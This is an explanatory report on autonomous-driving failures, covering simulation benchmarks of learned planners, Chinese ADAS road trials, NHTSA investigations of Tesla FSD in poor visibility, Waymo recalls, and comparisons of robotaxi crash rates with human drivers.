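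Lidar gave TransFuser++ the best results of the learned systems on the changed routes, but it still scored poorly on some of them. Unfamiliar obstacles in the lane reduced the four better learned systems to scores between 11 and 23, although the obstacles showed up clearly in the lidar points. The team also put a wall across the road, usually with a photograph of a road printed on it. All four systems' scores fell from about 100 to 0. SimLingo adjusted its path to the road in the picture. A lidar measures the distance to a wall regardless of what is printed on it, so TransFuser++ had the information it needed to stop, but its network hadn't learned to use it.

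People and animals in unusual places caused other errors. SimLingo hit a group of pedestrians walking along the lane in 87% of runs. Its written output often described a car or cyclist that wasn't there, presumably because it had followed cars and cyclists in training. When animals replaced pedestrians, TransFuser++ and HiP-AD reacted better to deer and zebras, which have long legs, than to pigs and crocodiles.

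The systems were better at ignoring harmless objects than at avoiding new obstacles, but PlanT 2.0 and SimLingo still drove about 10% slower when irrelevant objects were nearby. SimLingo slowed for roadworks in the next lane, and PlanT 2.0 swerved around a mailbox that wasn't in its way. Slowing or swerving unnecessarily can cause a crash if another car is close behind or alongside.

The rule-based planner, PDMLite-F2D, did so well partly because Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended it to handle the new situations. Its score shows that the routes are drivable, but doesn't show that rule-based planners can handle situations they weren't designed for. PDMLite-F2D also has perfect information, while a real rule-based car would have to deal with perception errors and outdated maps.

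Scores on this test have since risen. *ROSE-Drive* (2026) adds a layer of task-specific software to existing models, and raised the success rate of one model, AutoMoT, from 64% to 89%. Its developers had adapted the software to the kinds of situations in Fail2Drive, but the driving score also rose on routes they had held out, from 79.5 to 91.8. Engineers can evidently fix failures like these once they know about them, but another unfamiliar obstacle may expose a different shortcut.

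### Tests of production cars

Physical tests use the whole car, with its real cameras, brakes and delays, and official ones check specific functions. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has added pass-or-fail tests of driver assistance to its ratings. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Tesla Model Y becomes first vehicle to pass NHTSA’s eight-point ADAS test* reports that the 2026 Model Y was the first car to pass them. The European ratings body Euro NCAP also assesses how well a system informs and cooperates with its driver. In its *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems*, Tesla did less well, partly because Euro NCAP considers the name "Autopilot" misleading.

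In July 2025 Dongchedi, a Chinese car website owned by ByteDance, staged realistic accidents with the state broadcaster CCTV. According to ChinaEVHome's *Dongchedi’s ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate* (2025), the trials put 36 cars through 15 scenarios on real motorways and city roads, using mannequins and mock vehicles. The motorway scenarios included broken-down vehicles and roadworks at night. A second round in city streets added pedestrians and two-wheelers, according to Electrek's *Tesla tops 2nd Chinese self-driving test, with deadly results from some brands*. All the cars had Level 2 systems.

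The average pass rate was 35.74%, according to iChongqing. Only 47% of the cars avoided danger in the night scenario with roadworks and a lorry, and 58% stopped for a child running into the road. Fifteen models passed none of their motorway scenarios. Tesla's Model 3 and Model X each passed five out of six on the motorway. In the city, the Model X passed eight out of nine and the Model 3 passed five.

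TechNode (2025) reports that the Model 3 was much better than the other cars at detecting a construction barrier and getting round broken-down vehicles, even though Tesla had no Chinese training data.

The trials set off an argument in China that spread abroad after Musk shared the videos (Luo, 2025, *Chinese Car Media Organizes ADAS Test, Triggering Safety Debate and Industry Response*). Dongchedi described the exercise as public education about the limits of driver assistance. As a ranking, it has obvious weaknesses. *Huge Chinese self-driving test puts 26 cars including Teslas through 234 simulations* (Davidson, 2025) reports 26 cars, nine scenarios and 234 runs for the city round, which works out at one run per car in each scenario. ChinaEVHome counts 183 motorway runs, too few for all 36 cars to have attempted all six scenarios. Other vehicles were also driving nearby (Electrek, 2025),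 which made the tests more realistic but harder to repeat identically for each car.

One run can't show whether a car usually passes or was lucky. If all 36 cars had the average chance of passing each scenario, about one would pass at least five out of six by luck. Small differences between cars are therefore meaningless, but luck doesn't easily explain why two Teslas did so well on the motorway and one of them did so again in the city.

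The results also don't show which sensors are better. Profit's *Tesla beats Chinese rivals in assisted driving test* (2025) lists Huawei among the companies that Tesla outperformed, and Huawei fits lidar to its more fully featured systems. Visor notes that some cars with excellent sensors failed to react at all, and cars from the same manufacturer often behaved differently in identical tests. A camera-only car with good software can beat a car with lidar and worse software. To measure what lidar adds, someone would have to run the same car through the same scenarios many times with the lidar on and off, using software trained for each setup.

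## Crash investigations and recalls of deployed vehicles

Crashes on public roads involve production software, real weather and hazards that no test designer chose, and investigators sometimes publish enough to show which part of a system failed. However, these crashes don't provide controlled comparisons of driving with and without lidar. The cases here are from the United States and involve Tesla's camera-only driver assistance and Waymo's robotaxis.

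### What crash reports and recalls can show

Investigations often start from crash reports. Under a standing order from the US regulator NHTSA, companies must report certain crashes that happen while driver assistance or automated driving is in use. One *NHTSA SGO crash report* from February 2026 records that a driverless Waymo was changing lanes on an Arizona freeway, in clear weather, when it and a passenger car collided. Such a report, filed by the company involved, establishes that a crash happened and in what conditions, but not who was at fault.

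When several reports are similar, NHTSA can open a preliminary evaluation and later upgrade it to an engineering analysis. If the company or the regulator concludes that there is a safety defect, the company must file a recall. Software recalls rarely require a garage visit, and in several of the cases below Waymo had updated every car before it filed. The company writes the recall report's explanation of the fault. Its engineers have the car's logs, so they are well placed to know the cause, but the company also has a reason to play down the fault.

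These investigations and recalls do not give a failure rate. NHTSA's main Tesla investigation lists nine crashes and covers roughly 3.2 million cars, or about three crashes per million cars. Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway roadworks 13 times in April and May 2026, and the recall covered 3,871 cars, or about 3,400 entries per million cars. The two figures are not comparable, although the second is some 1,200 times the first, because Waymo's counts entries into roadworks, with or without a collision, while Tesla's counts only known crashes. Tesla drivers also take over before many errors become crashes, and a robotaxi covers far more miles in a day than a private car. A fair comparison needs miles driven and matching definitions, which studies of fleet crash rates try to provide.

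Nor can a recall prove that a car's design caused the failure. For that, one would have to know that a different design with equally good software would have coped. The records are better at locating the fault, which in these cases lies in one or more of five parts:

- Sensing: the sensors didn't capture the hazard well enough.
- The map: it was wrong, out of date or incomplete.
- Object judgement: the software detected something but misjudged what it was or how much it mattered.
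- Priority between hazards: the software recognised two competing demands and put the wrong one first.
- Self-monitoring: the system didn't notice in time that it needed to slow down or get help, or the help didn't come.

### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

On 17 October 2024 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD, covering about 2.4 million cars. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. In one, the car struck and killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury. NHTSA's first question was whether FSD could detect poor visibility and respond to it properly.

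NHTSA finished this stage on 18 March 2026 and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. By then it had identified nine crashes, still with one death. Its closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), defines the alleged defect more specifically than in 2024, as a failure of degradation detection in which FSD didn't recognise that its view was poor and warn the driver properly.

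In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD mostly failed to detect common conditions that were impairing its view, or gave no alert "until immediately before the crash occurred". Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD had either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

That resembles Guo and Song's test, in which AutoVLA planned a path straight through a hazard covered by artificial dirt. The resemblance is only suggestive, since Tesla's network is different and the crash records don't include its internal outputs. But a network that fills an unreadable part of the image with empty road would fail in this way, and nothing would trigger a warning.

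An alert shortly before a collision is of little use at high speed. Suppose a supervising driver needs two seconds to understand the alert and brake, and the car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) towards a stopped vehicle. The car covers 60 m before the brakes act and, decelerating at 6 m/s², another 75 m before it stops. At its original speed it would cover those 135 m in 4.5 seconds, so braking alone can't prevent the collision if the alert comes any later than that. If the alert comes only one second before the collision, the car hits the stopped vehicle before the brakes act.

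Tesla built its degradation detector when it moved from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, and sent the detector to new and existing cars as a software update. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began work on an improved detector the next day.

Tesla estimated that the improved version "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This claim is weak because an earlier alert could affect a crash without preventing it, and the update would apparently not have changed the other six. The total of nine is also uncertain, because Tesla said limits in its internal data and labelling prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period.

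On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla also said that a breakthrough in "direct photon counting" eliminates the degradation glare causes. The name suggests that the network works from the camera's raw light readings instead of a processed picture, which could recover detail that processing discards. It couldn't recover detail from pixels that the sun had already driven to their maximum value, and it would do little about dust between the camera and the car in front. In March 2026, NHTSA still had no information on when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

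### "Radar Saves Us"

The engineering analysis covers every Tesla on which FSD has ever been activated in the United States. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026) gives the total as about 3.2 million cars and describes this stage as the last before NHTSA either closes a case or seeks a recall.

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla a letter with 24 requests, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). In the fourth, it asked for emails, meeting notes, test records and data related to "Radar Saves Us", an internal document that Tesla had handed over during the first stage. NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to changes in the degradation detector and to what Tesla understood about the limits of a vision-only system. The document is not public. It might record a general conclusion that the cars needed radar, or only a few incidents in which radar helped.

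NHTSA also asked in the letter how far away each sensor can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and direct sunlight. It asked for the delay between an obscured area coming into view, the system recognising it, and the driver getting an alert. For two versions of the detector, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", it requested the number of correct alarms, false alarms, missed cases, and training examples showing fog, glare or dust. These figures would let an outsider judge the detector properly, but no comparable figures are public.

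The warning may also have become easier for drivers to miss, which would make it a weaker safeguard even if the system detected every problem. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asked Tesla why it made the changes and what testing it had done. The crash circumstances suggested to the agency that drivers may not have known FSD had met conditions it couldn't handle.

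Tesla says publicly that its cameras are sufficient. The letter quotes Tesla's post that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions" and Elon Musk's reply, "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", to a complaint about fog, rain and sunlight. Tesla states in smaller print on its website that FSD requires active supervision and doesn't make the car autonomous. NHTSA asked whether such posts imply more capability than the system has.

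Tesla has given another reason for dropping radar besides Musk's objection that sensors can conflict. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026) reports that Tesla developed its own high-precision radar and fitted it to some Model S and Model X cars, then gave it up on the grounds that radar lowered the system's effective signal-to-noise ratio. 快科技, citing the US site Electrek, reports that Tesla engineers had warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras, but Musk overruled them. It also says he later conceded in a private message that high-resolution radar with vision would beat vision alone, though he thought no good enough radar existed at the time.

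Musk's objection about conflicting sensors doesn't address the defect that NHTSA alleges. A car with only cameras has to use the degraded images to detect that the cameras have stopped working well. A second sensor would help even if the planner never used it for steering. If a radar keeps detecting a vehicle 80 m ahead while the cameras show an empty lane, the disagreement is a sign that one of them has a problem, and the car can slow down before determining which.

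Radar might not have prevented the nine crashes. Many driver-assistance systems discount radar echoes from stationary objects, because bridges and road signs produce them constantly, and a low-resolution radar may not pick out a pedestrian. Radar is more likely to have changed the outcome of the further crashes that Tesla disclosed, in which the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or didn't detect it.

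Tesla had to reply to the letter by 12 August 2026 or face penalties of up to $27,874 a day. On 5 December, 试驾备忘录 described the investigation as still under way. This news item is a weak source because AI wrote it from public information. It also reports that version 15 of FSD, released in November, changed how the car controls its speed in bad weather. That is the right thing to change, since a car that slows to match how far it can see depends less on the driver. No published figures show how well the change works.

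### False braking and unexplained stops

A detector can also err in the opposite direction. In 2022 NHTSA began investigating complaints that Model 3 and Model Y cars were slowing down unexpectedly. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the agency closed the case on 2 July 2026. There had been 300 such reports when the investigation opened, and there were 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA also found that the braking didn't move the cars sideways in their lanes or shorten the gap to the vehicle behind enough to cause a collision.

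Tesla had released software in early 2022 to reduce the problem, and the drop in reports is consistent with that fix working. But reporting is voluntary, and owners may have stopped complaining because they had grown used to the problem.

The closure came on the same date as NHTSA's letter about poor visibility, and a trade-off connects the two cases. Software brakes when the estimated likelihood of an obstacle passes a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false braking but also makes the car slower to react to a faint shape in fog, unless perception improves at the same time. In one of its 24 requests, NHTSA asks Tesla for every change it has made since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and for each change's effect on missed detections. Tesla's answer could show whether its success in reducing false braking contributed to the poor-visibility problem.

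Some serious crashes can't be classified because the relevant parts of the record are redacted. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two cases that Electrek matched to federal reports. On 6 October 2025, a 2020 Model 3 stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida at about 9.25 pm. A lorry clipped it and pushed it into another, killing the driver. On 31 October, another 2020 Model 3 stopped on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona, just after 3 am, and a pickup truck hit it from behind, killing the driver.

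In both cases Tesla reported that a driver-assistance system was verified as engaged and that the car's speed was zero. It withheld the narrative, the software version and the entry on whether the car was within its operating area as confidential business information. The software may have braked for something that wasn't there, or it may have stopped the car as a safety measure because the driver had stopped responding. The public record fits either explanation. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported three more fatal crashes in which one of Tesla's systems was recorded as engaged, and the same difficulty with redacted records.

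This affects any comparison with Waymo. Its recall reports explain its faults in some detail, so more is known about them, but that doesn't mean Waymo's cars have more faults.

### A utility pole, gates and chains

On 21 May 2024 an empty Waymo in Phoenix was pulling over at low speed in an alley when it ran into a wooden utility pole. In Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) the company lists four conditions that had to coincide:

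- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception software had given the pole a low "damage score", its estimate of the harm in hitting something.
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

The car had evidently detected the pole, since the software had scored it. The map also seems to have been part of the problem, even though the alley was drivable right up to the pole and a driver with no map would know not to hit it. Waymo describes its map update as making the map meet the company's own specifications near poles, which implies that the map had fallen short of them.

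The two faults had also hidden each other. As long as the map put a hard edge in front of a pole, the car stayed away from the pole, so a bad damage score did no harm and would not have been noticeable from the way the car drove. Backup layers prevent crashes but also hide the errors they compensate for, so engineers have to test each layer with the others switched off to find those errors. Waymo corrected both the software and the map, and all 672 cars had the two updates by 6 June.

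Waymo's cars have hit gates and chains more often than they hit the pole, and Waymo has explained those collisions in less detail. When NHTSA began examining Waymo's cars in May 2024, it cited seven collisions with such barriers. Waymo later disclosed nine more, bringing the total to 16 between December 2022 and December 2024, all without injuries. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes them to how the system detected the object or how it responded to the detection. This explanation includes failures of both sensing and judgement, but not the number of collisions due to each.

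The cars could plausibly have failed to detect the barriers, or detected them and wrongly predicted that they would move. A chain across a driveway is thin, so few laser pulses hit it and it covers few pixels in a camera image. A gate is easy to detect, but software could mistake it for something about to move. A map can record where a gate is but not whether it is currently shut. Waymo says the software it released in November 2024 "significantly reduced" the likelihood of such collisions, but gives no number. It filed the recall, for 1,212 cars, in May 2025, more than four months after the last car had received the update.

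### Stopped school buses

In US states, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping for such buses. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes this to a conflict between stopping for the bus and a feature that keeps the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The feature had caused no such trouble until Waymo's release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus could determine that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the path.

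The software had detected the bus and was designed to stop for it, but an update to prediction changed the input to a decision that nobody had meant to alter. This can happen in any system with several parts, learned or handwritten. Testing only the new predictor's accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, since the predictor might well have been better than the old one.

Waymo knew of 12 police citations connected with the fault between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions. Its engineers identified the cause in October, within about six weeks of the first known event, and all 3,067 cars had new software by 17 November. The updated software prioritized staying stopped for the bus over getting out of the way.

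Waymo's earlier recall may not have stopped the school bus incidents. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether an earlier recall fixed the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. In its filing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), the agency said that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The total number of incidents is not public. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

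Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after the fix, so either the fault Waymo identified wasn't the only one or the repair didn't cover every case. Most of the incidents came after the fix, but that doesn't show that it had no effect. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix. If NHTSA counted incidents over a longer period afterwards, or if publicity led schools to report more of them, most would fall after the fix even if each car had become more careful.

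### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. Its software detected water that the car might not be able to cross, and the car slowed down but kept going. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the defect is that the car "may slow but not stop" on faster roads. The recall covered 3,791 cars.

Sensing may have contributed, because neither cameras nor lidar can easily measure the depth of muddy water. But the software had recognised a serious hazard and still responded wrongly. The restriction to faster roads suggests that the planner may have given too much weight to the risk of a collision from behind if the car stopped suddenly on a 40 mph road, though Waymo doesn't confirm this.

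Responding to a flood requires the same kind of judgement as responding to the puddle in Ashok Elluswamy's argument against handwritten rules, but with more at stake. Waymo's software evidently handled it badly. That lends some weight to his point that such judgements are hard, but it isn't evidence that a network trained on human driving would do better, since many people drive into floods.

On the day of the incident, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, using weather-related controls and changes to the map. These interim restrictions made the cars less likely to have to assess water, but did not make them better at it. NHTSA noted in its acknowledgement of the recall that the final remedy was still under development, and asked Waymo for an amended report describing it.

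### Closed freeway lanes

The same spring, Waymo's cars entered freeway roadworks 13 times. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six entries in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, in which the car failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned roadworks. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into the lanes where crews were working.

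According to Waymo, the software had failed to recognise the roadworks, had given too much priority to avoiding some other hazard on the freeway, or both. Some cars may therefore have entered the closed lane to avoid a different hazard. A car that steers between cones has probably detected them, at least as obstacles. More laser points wouldn't have fixed the fault, because the software either didn't interpret a row of cones as closing the lane or gave the closure too little weight against something else.

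These failures resemble those of the learned planners in Fail2Drive, which had learned in simulation to recognize roadworks by the wrong cue. Waymo doesn't say whether the faulty part was learned, so outsiders can't check whether its failures had the same cause.

The map may also have contributed to the Phoenix cases. Waymo doesn't name it as a cause, but the roadworks were planned, so somebody knew about them before the cars set out. If the closures had been on the map, the cars could have avoided those ramps without detecting a sign. A stored map that shows a closed ramp as open is worse than no information if the software relies on it. Part of the remedy was better advance knowledge of planned roadworks.

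The 13 entries are also not independent evidence, because all the cars run much the same software. If one misreads a closure, the next will probably misread it too, whereas a human driver's wrong turn past the cones doesn't make other drivers repeat it. In a fleet the error repeats until the company intervenes, as Waymo did by restricting freeway driving after each group of incidents.

The rest of the remedy was new software, which every driverless car had by 29 June. It recognises roadworks better, gives them higher priority than other hazards and slows the car when it may already be inside them. Remote staff can also do more to help a car that has entered roadworks. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June.

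The problem had returned by the autumn. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three Waymos entered an active closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. A day later, another tried to overtake police cars that were holding back traffic in a rolling roadblock on Interstate 280. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that it drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. A stored map could not have included the roadblock, but every vehicle in it was in plain view, and the car seems to have treated the police as slow traffic.

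California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" into active roadworks despite earlier corrective action (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo replied that the incidents near the Route 101 site had involved no collisions or injuries, and that it was working with the state to resume freeway trips. It then stopped freeway trips in its other markets too. The California halt was the second in the state that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

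Waymo filed a new recall for closed freeway lanes on 19 November, covering 4,488 cars. Rivers counts 11 incidents, eight between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November, none with a collision. The June software, which was supposed to deal with roadworks, didn't stop cars from entering closed lanes. Without the number of freeway miles, nobody outside the company can tell whether it made entries rarer. At the end of November Waymo had no permanent fix, and its cars were staying off freeways.

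### A hidden officer and a power cut

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, after a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the car had followed the officer's directions, but something then temporarily hid the officer from view. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. Waymo had finished updating its cars on 6 November.

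This is an unusual case of scene occlusion because the car needed to remember an instruction from someone it could no longer observe, and that person wasn't in danger of being hit. Lidar gives no advantage here. SparseDrive made a similar mistake in the BeyondSight example.

A different kind of failure stopped Waymo's cars in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo explained at the time that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as the law requires of human drivers, but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff before proceeding. With so many signals out at once, the requests piled up, and cars waiting at junctions added to the congestion. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* lists a blackout among the company's earlier "knowledge gaps", but missing knowledge doesn't seem to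 have been the main problem.

Each car requested confirmation as a precaution, and on an ordinary day a single broken signal would have caused little delay. But the system was designed on the assumption that cars would need help at different times, and a power cut gives a whole fleet the same problem at once. The Tesla crashes in fog show the opposite weakness in self-monitoring, because the system requested the driver's help too late or not at all.

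### Which part failed

The table sorts the cases by the part at fault. Where no company or regulator has stated the cause, the entry is an inference from what happened and is worded as one.

| Case | Part that failed | Role of the HD map |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla, glare, fog and dust | Sensing and self-monitoring | No such map |
| Tesla, unexpected braking | Probably object judgement | No such map |
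| Tesla, stops in freeway lanes | Unknown | No such map |
| Waymo, utility pole | Map and object judgement | Part of the cause and of the remedy |
| Waymo, gates and chains | Sensing or object judgement | None reported |
| Waymo, school buses | Priority between hazards, after a change in prediction | None reported |
| Waymo, flooded road | Object judgement, perhaps priority between hazards | Part of the interim remedy |
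| Waymo, roadworks in spring | Object judgement, priority between hazards or both | Probably lacked the Phoenix closures |
| Waymo, closed lanes in autumn | Not published | Not published |
| Waymo, police roadblock | Probably object judgement | None likely |
| Waymo, hidden officer | Probably object judgement, after scene occlusion | None reported |
| Waymo, power cut | Self-monitoring, through overloaded remote help | None reported |

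A Waymo vehicle struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica in January 2026. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are still investigating the cause, so the case has no entry.

Poor sensing is central to the Tesla visibility crashes and at most a partial explanation for Waymo's crashes. Lidar and radar probably explain some of the difference, but Waymo also keeps its cars off certain roads in certain weather, as the flood recall shows, whereas Tesla's customers can switch FSD on almost anywhere. A fleet that avoids bad conditions will have fewer crashes in them whatever sensors it uses. The two companies' records also differ in what they include. When a Tesla drifts into a closed lane, the driver usually steers it out again, and no recall report describes the event.

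The role of maps in these cases is mixed. A missing edge in the map's detailed geometry helped to cause the utility pole crash, and adding such edges was part of the repair. In the flood recall, Waymo used the map to keep cars away from risky roads, which doesn't require kerbs mapped to within centimetres. An ordinary navigation map with the road marked closed would do, and a Tesla could receive one too. The flood remedy is therefore evidence for controlling where a fleet drives more than for HD maps. Maps also can't help with a hazard that arises after the last update, as happened in most of the cases in the table.

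In several of Waymo's failures, the sensors detected the object, but the software misjudged what it meant or which of two demands took priority. A single camera-based network has to make the same decisions. It may make them better because it has learned from millions of human examples, or worse because school buses with their stop arms out are rare in driving data. The recall reports don't specify which faulty parts were learned and which were handwritten, so they aren't enough to determine whether such a network would do better.

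These investigations and recalls give some support to Waymo's case for structure that engineers can inspect. Within weeks, Waymo had identified the feature, the software release and the change in prediction that made its cars pull away from school buses. Tesla, by contrast, told NHTSA that limits in its data prevented it from finding all the crashes of one type, though that reflects how it labels its records as much as how its network works. But explaining a mistake was not enough to fix it. Waymo had explanations for its cars' mistakes around school buses and roadworks, and the cars kept making both after the repairs.

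## Crash rates of deployed fleets

Calculating a fleet's crash rate requires the distance it has driven, and Waymo is the only US robotaxi company that publishes how far its cars drive without a human driver. Tesla publishes collision rates for supervised driving, using its own definitions.

### Waymo's driverless miles

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, about 100 million of them since the start of the year. About 90% were in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, and the rest were in Austin and Atlanta. The table compares Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of fault. Waymo leaves out freeways because it has driven too few miles on them, so the rates don't reflect how its cars handle freeway roadworks.

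| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag fired in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag fired in the car itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The result for serious injuries is based on very few crashes, about three where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo calculates its confidence intervals from the Poisson distribution, which describes how much a count of rare, independent events varies by chance. A count of three is compatible with a long-run average from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be between 85% and 99%. For injuries of any severity, the count is about 183 against an expected 1,024, so the range is narrower, from 79% to 85%. These ranges account for chance but not for errors in the human benchmark. The count of serious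 crashes could also rise, because Waymo marks a case as "unknown" if it can't obtain the police report in time.

The reduction varies a lot by type of crash. The next table covers crashes with any injury.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
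| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Following an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. In most of them another driver probably hit the Waymo, and better sensors can do little to prevent that when the car is stopped at a red light. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) studied federal reports from all US robotaxi operators. In the more severe rear-end crashes, the driverless car hit the vehicle in front 12 times for every 100 times it was hit from behind. For human drivers the two numbers are equal.

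### The human benchmark

Waymo must report any contact that causes damage, while human drivers often don't report even crashes that injure someone. The human benchmark comes from police records, so Waymo compares only outcomes that both sources record fairly reliably. It also raises the human injury crash rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower than the human rate instead of 82% lower.

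A crash rate also depends on whether it counts crashes or crashed vehicles. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. A robotaxi that hits someone else's car after 100 miles has done no worse than either driver, but its rate would look twice as high if compared with one crash per 200 miles. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles for both its own fleet and the human drivers it is compared with. Nationally, there are 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

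Waymo then adjusts the benchmark for where its cars drive. Suppose people have 6 injury crashes per million miles in a city centre and 2 in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving in the centre. Their average is 3. If a robotaxi fleet does three-quarters of its driving in the centre, the fair benchmark is 5. Waymo makes this calculation for small areas of each city. It can't do the same for time of day, because the records of human mileage are annual averages. The comparison also includes little driving in snow, because none of Waymo's cities gets much.

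The method comes from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's own researchers. In 2024, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published a comparison covering 7.1 million miles, and in 2025 they published another covering 56.7 million. Jang gives the 2024 result as 80% fewer injury crashes, so the estimate has hardly changed since then, while the mileage has grown nearly fortyfold.

An empty robotaxi has nobody inside to injure, which lowers its injury rate without making its driving any safer. About half of the driverless cars in Jang's data were empty when they crashed. Among the more severe crashes, someone was injured in 28% of those involving driverless cars, 44% of those involving driverless cars with passengers, and 66% of those involving human-driven cars. Jang attributes about 42% of the gap in severity to empty cars. If all of Waymo's crashes had injured people as often as those with passengers,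 its injury rate would still be roughly 72% below the benchmark. Waymo also points out that airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off airbags have fallen just as much.

The best outside check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent US research body. Its researchers reviewed 736 crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged that an ordinary driver would have reported only 22% of the crashes to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 59% to 75%.

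The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also reports that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. If Waymo's cars often braked for no reason, other vehicles would probably rear-end them more often than this.

The results for San Francisco are harder to reconcile. IIHS found 35% fewer crashes there, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. IIHS included crashes that only damaged property, its data ran through the end of 2024, and the two studies built their human baselines differently. It isn't clear how much each difference contributes to the gap. IIHS also had to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

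Insurance claims avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on what drivers tell the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo that covered 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general. The reductions were 86% and 90% compared with people driving recent models, so little of Waymo's advantage comes from having newer cars.

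### Tesla's supervised miles

Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025) reports 715 major collisions in more than 3.6 billion North American miles with Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) engaged, or one every 5.1 million miles. Tesla put the US average at one every 699,000 miles and advertised seven times fewer major collisions with FSD. By February 2026 the FSD figure was one every 5.3 million miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*.

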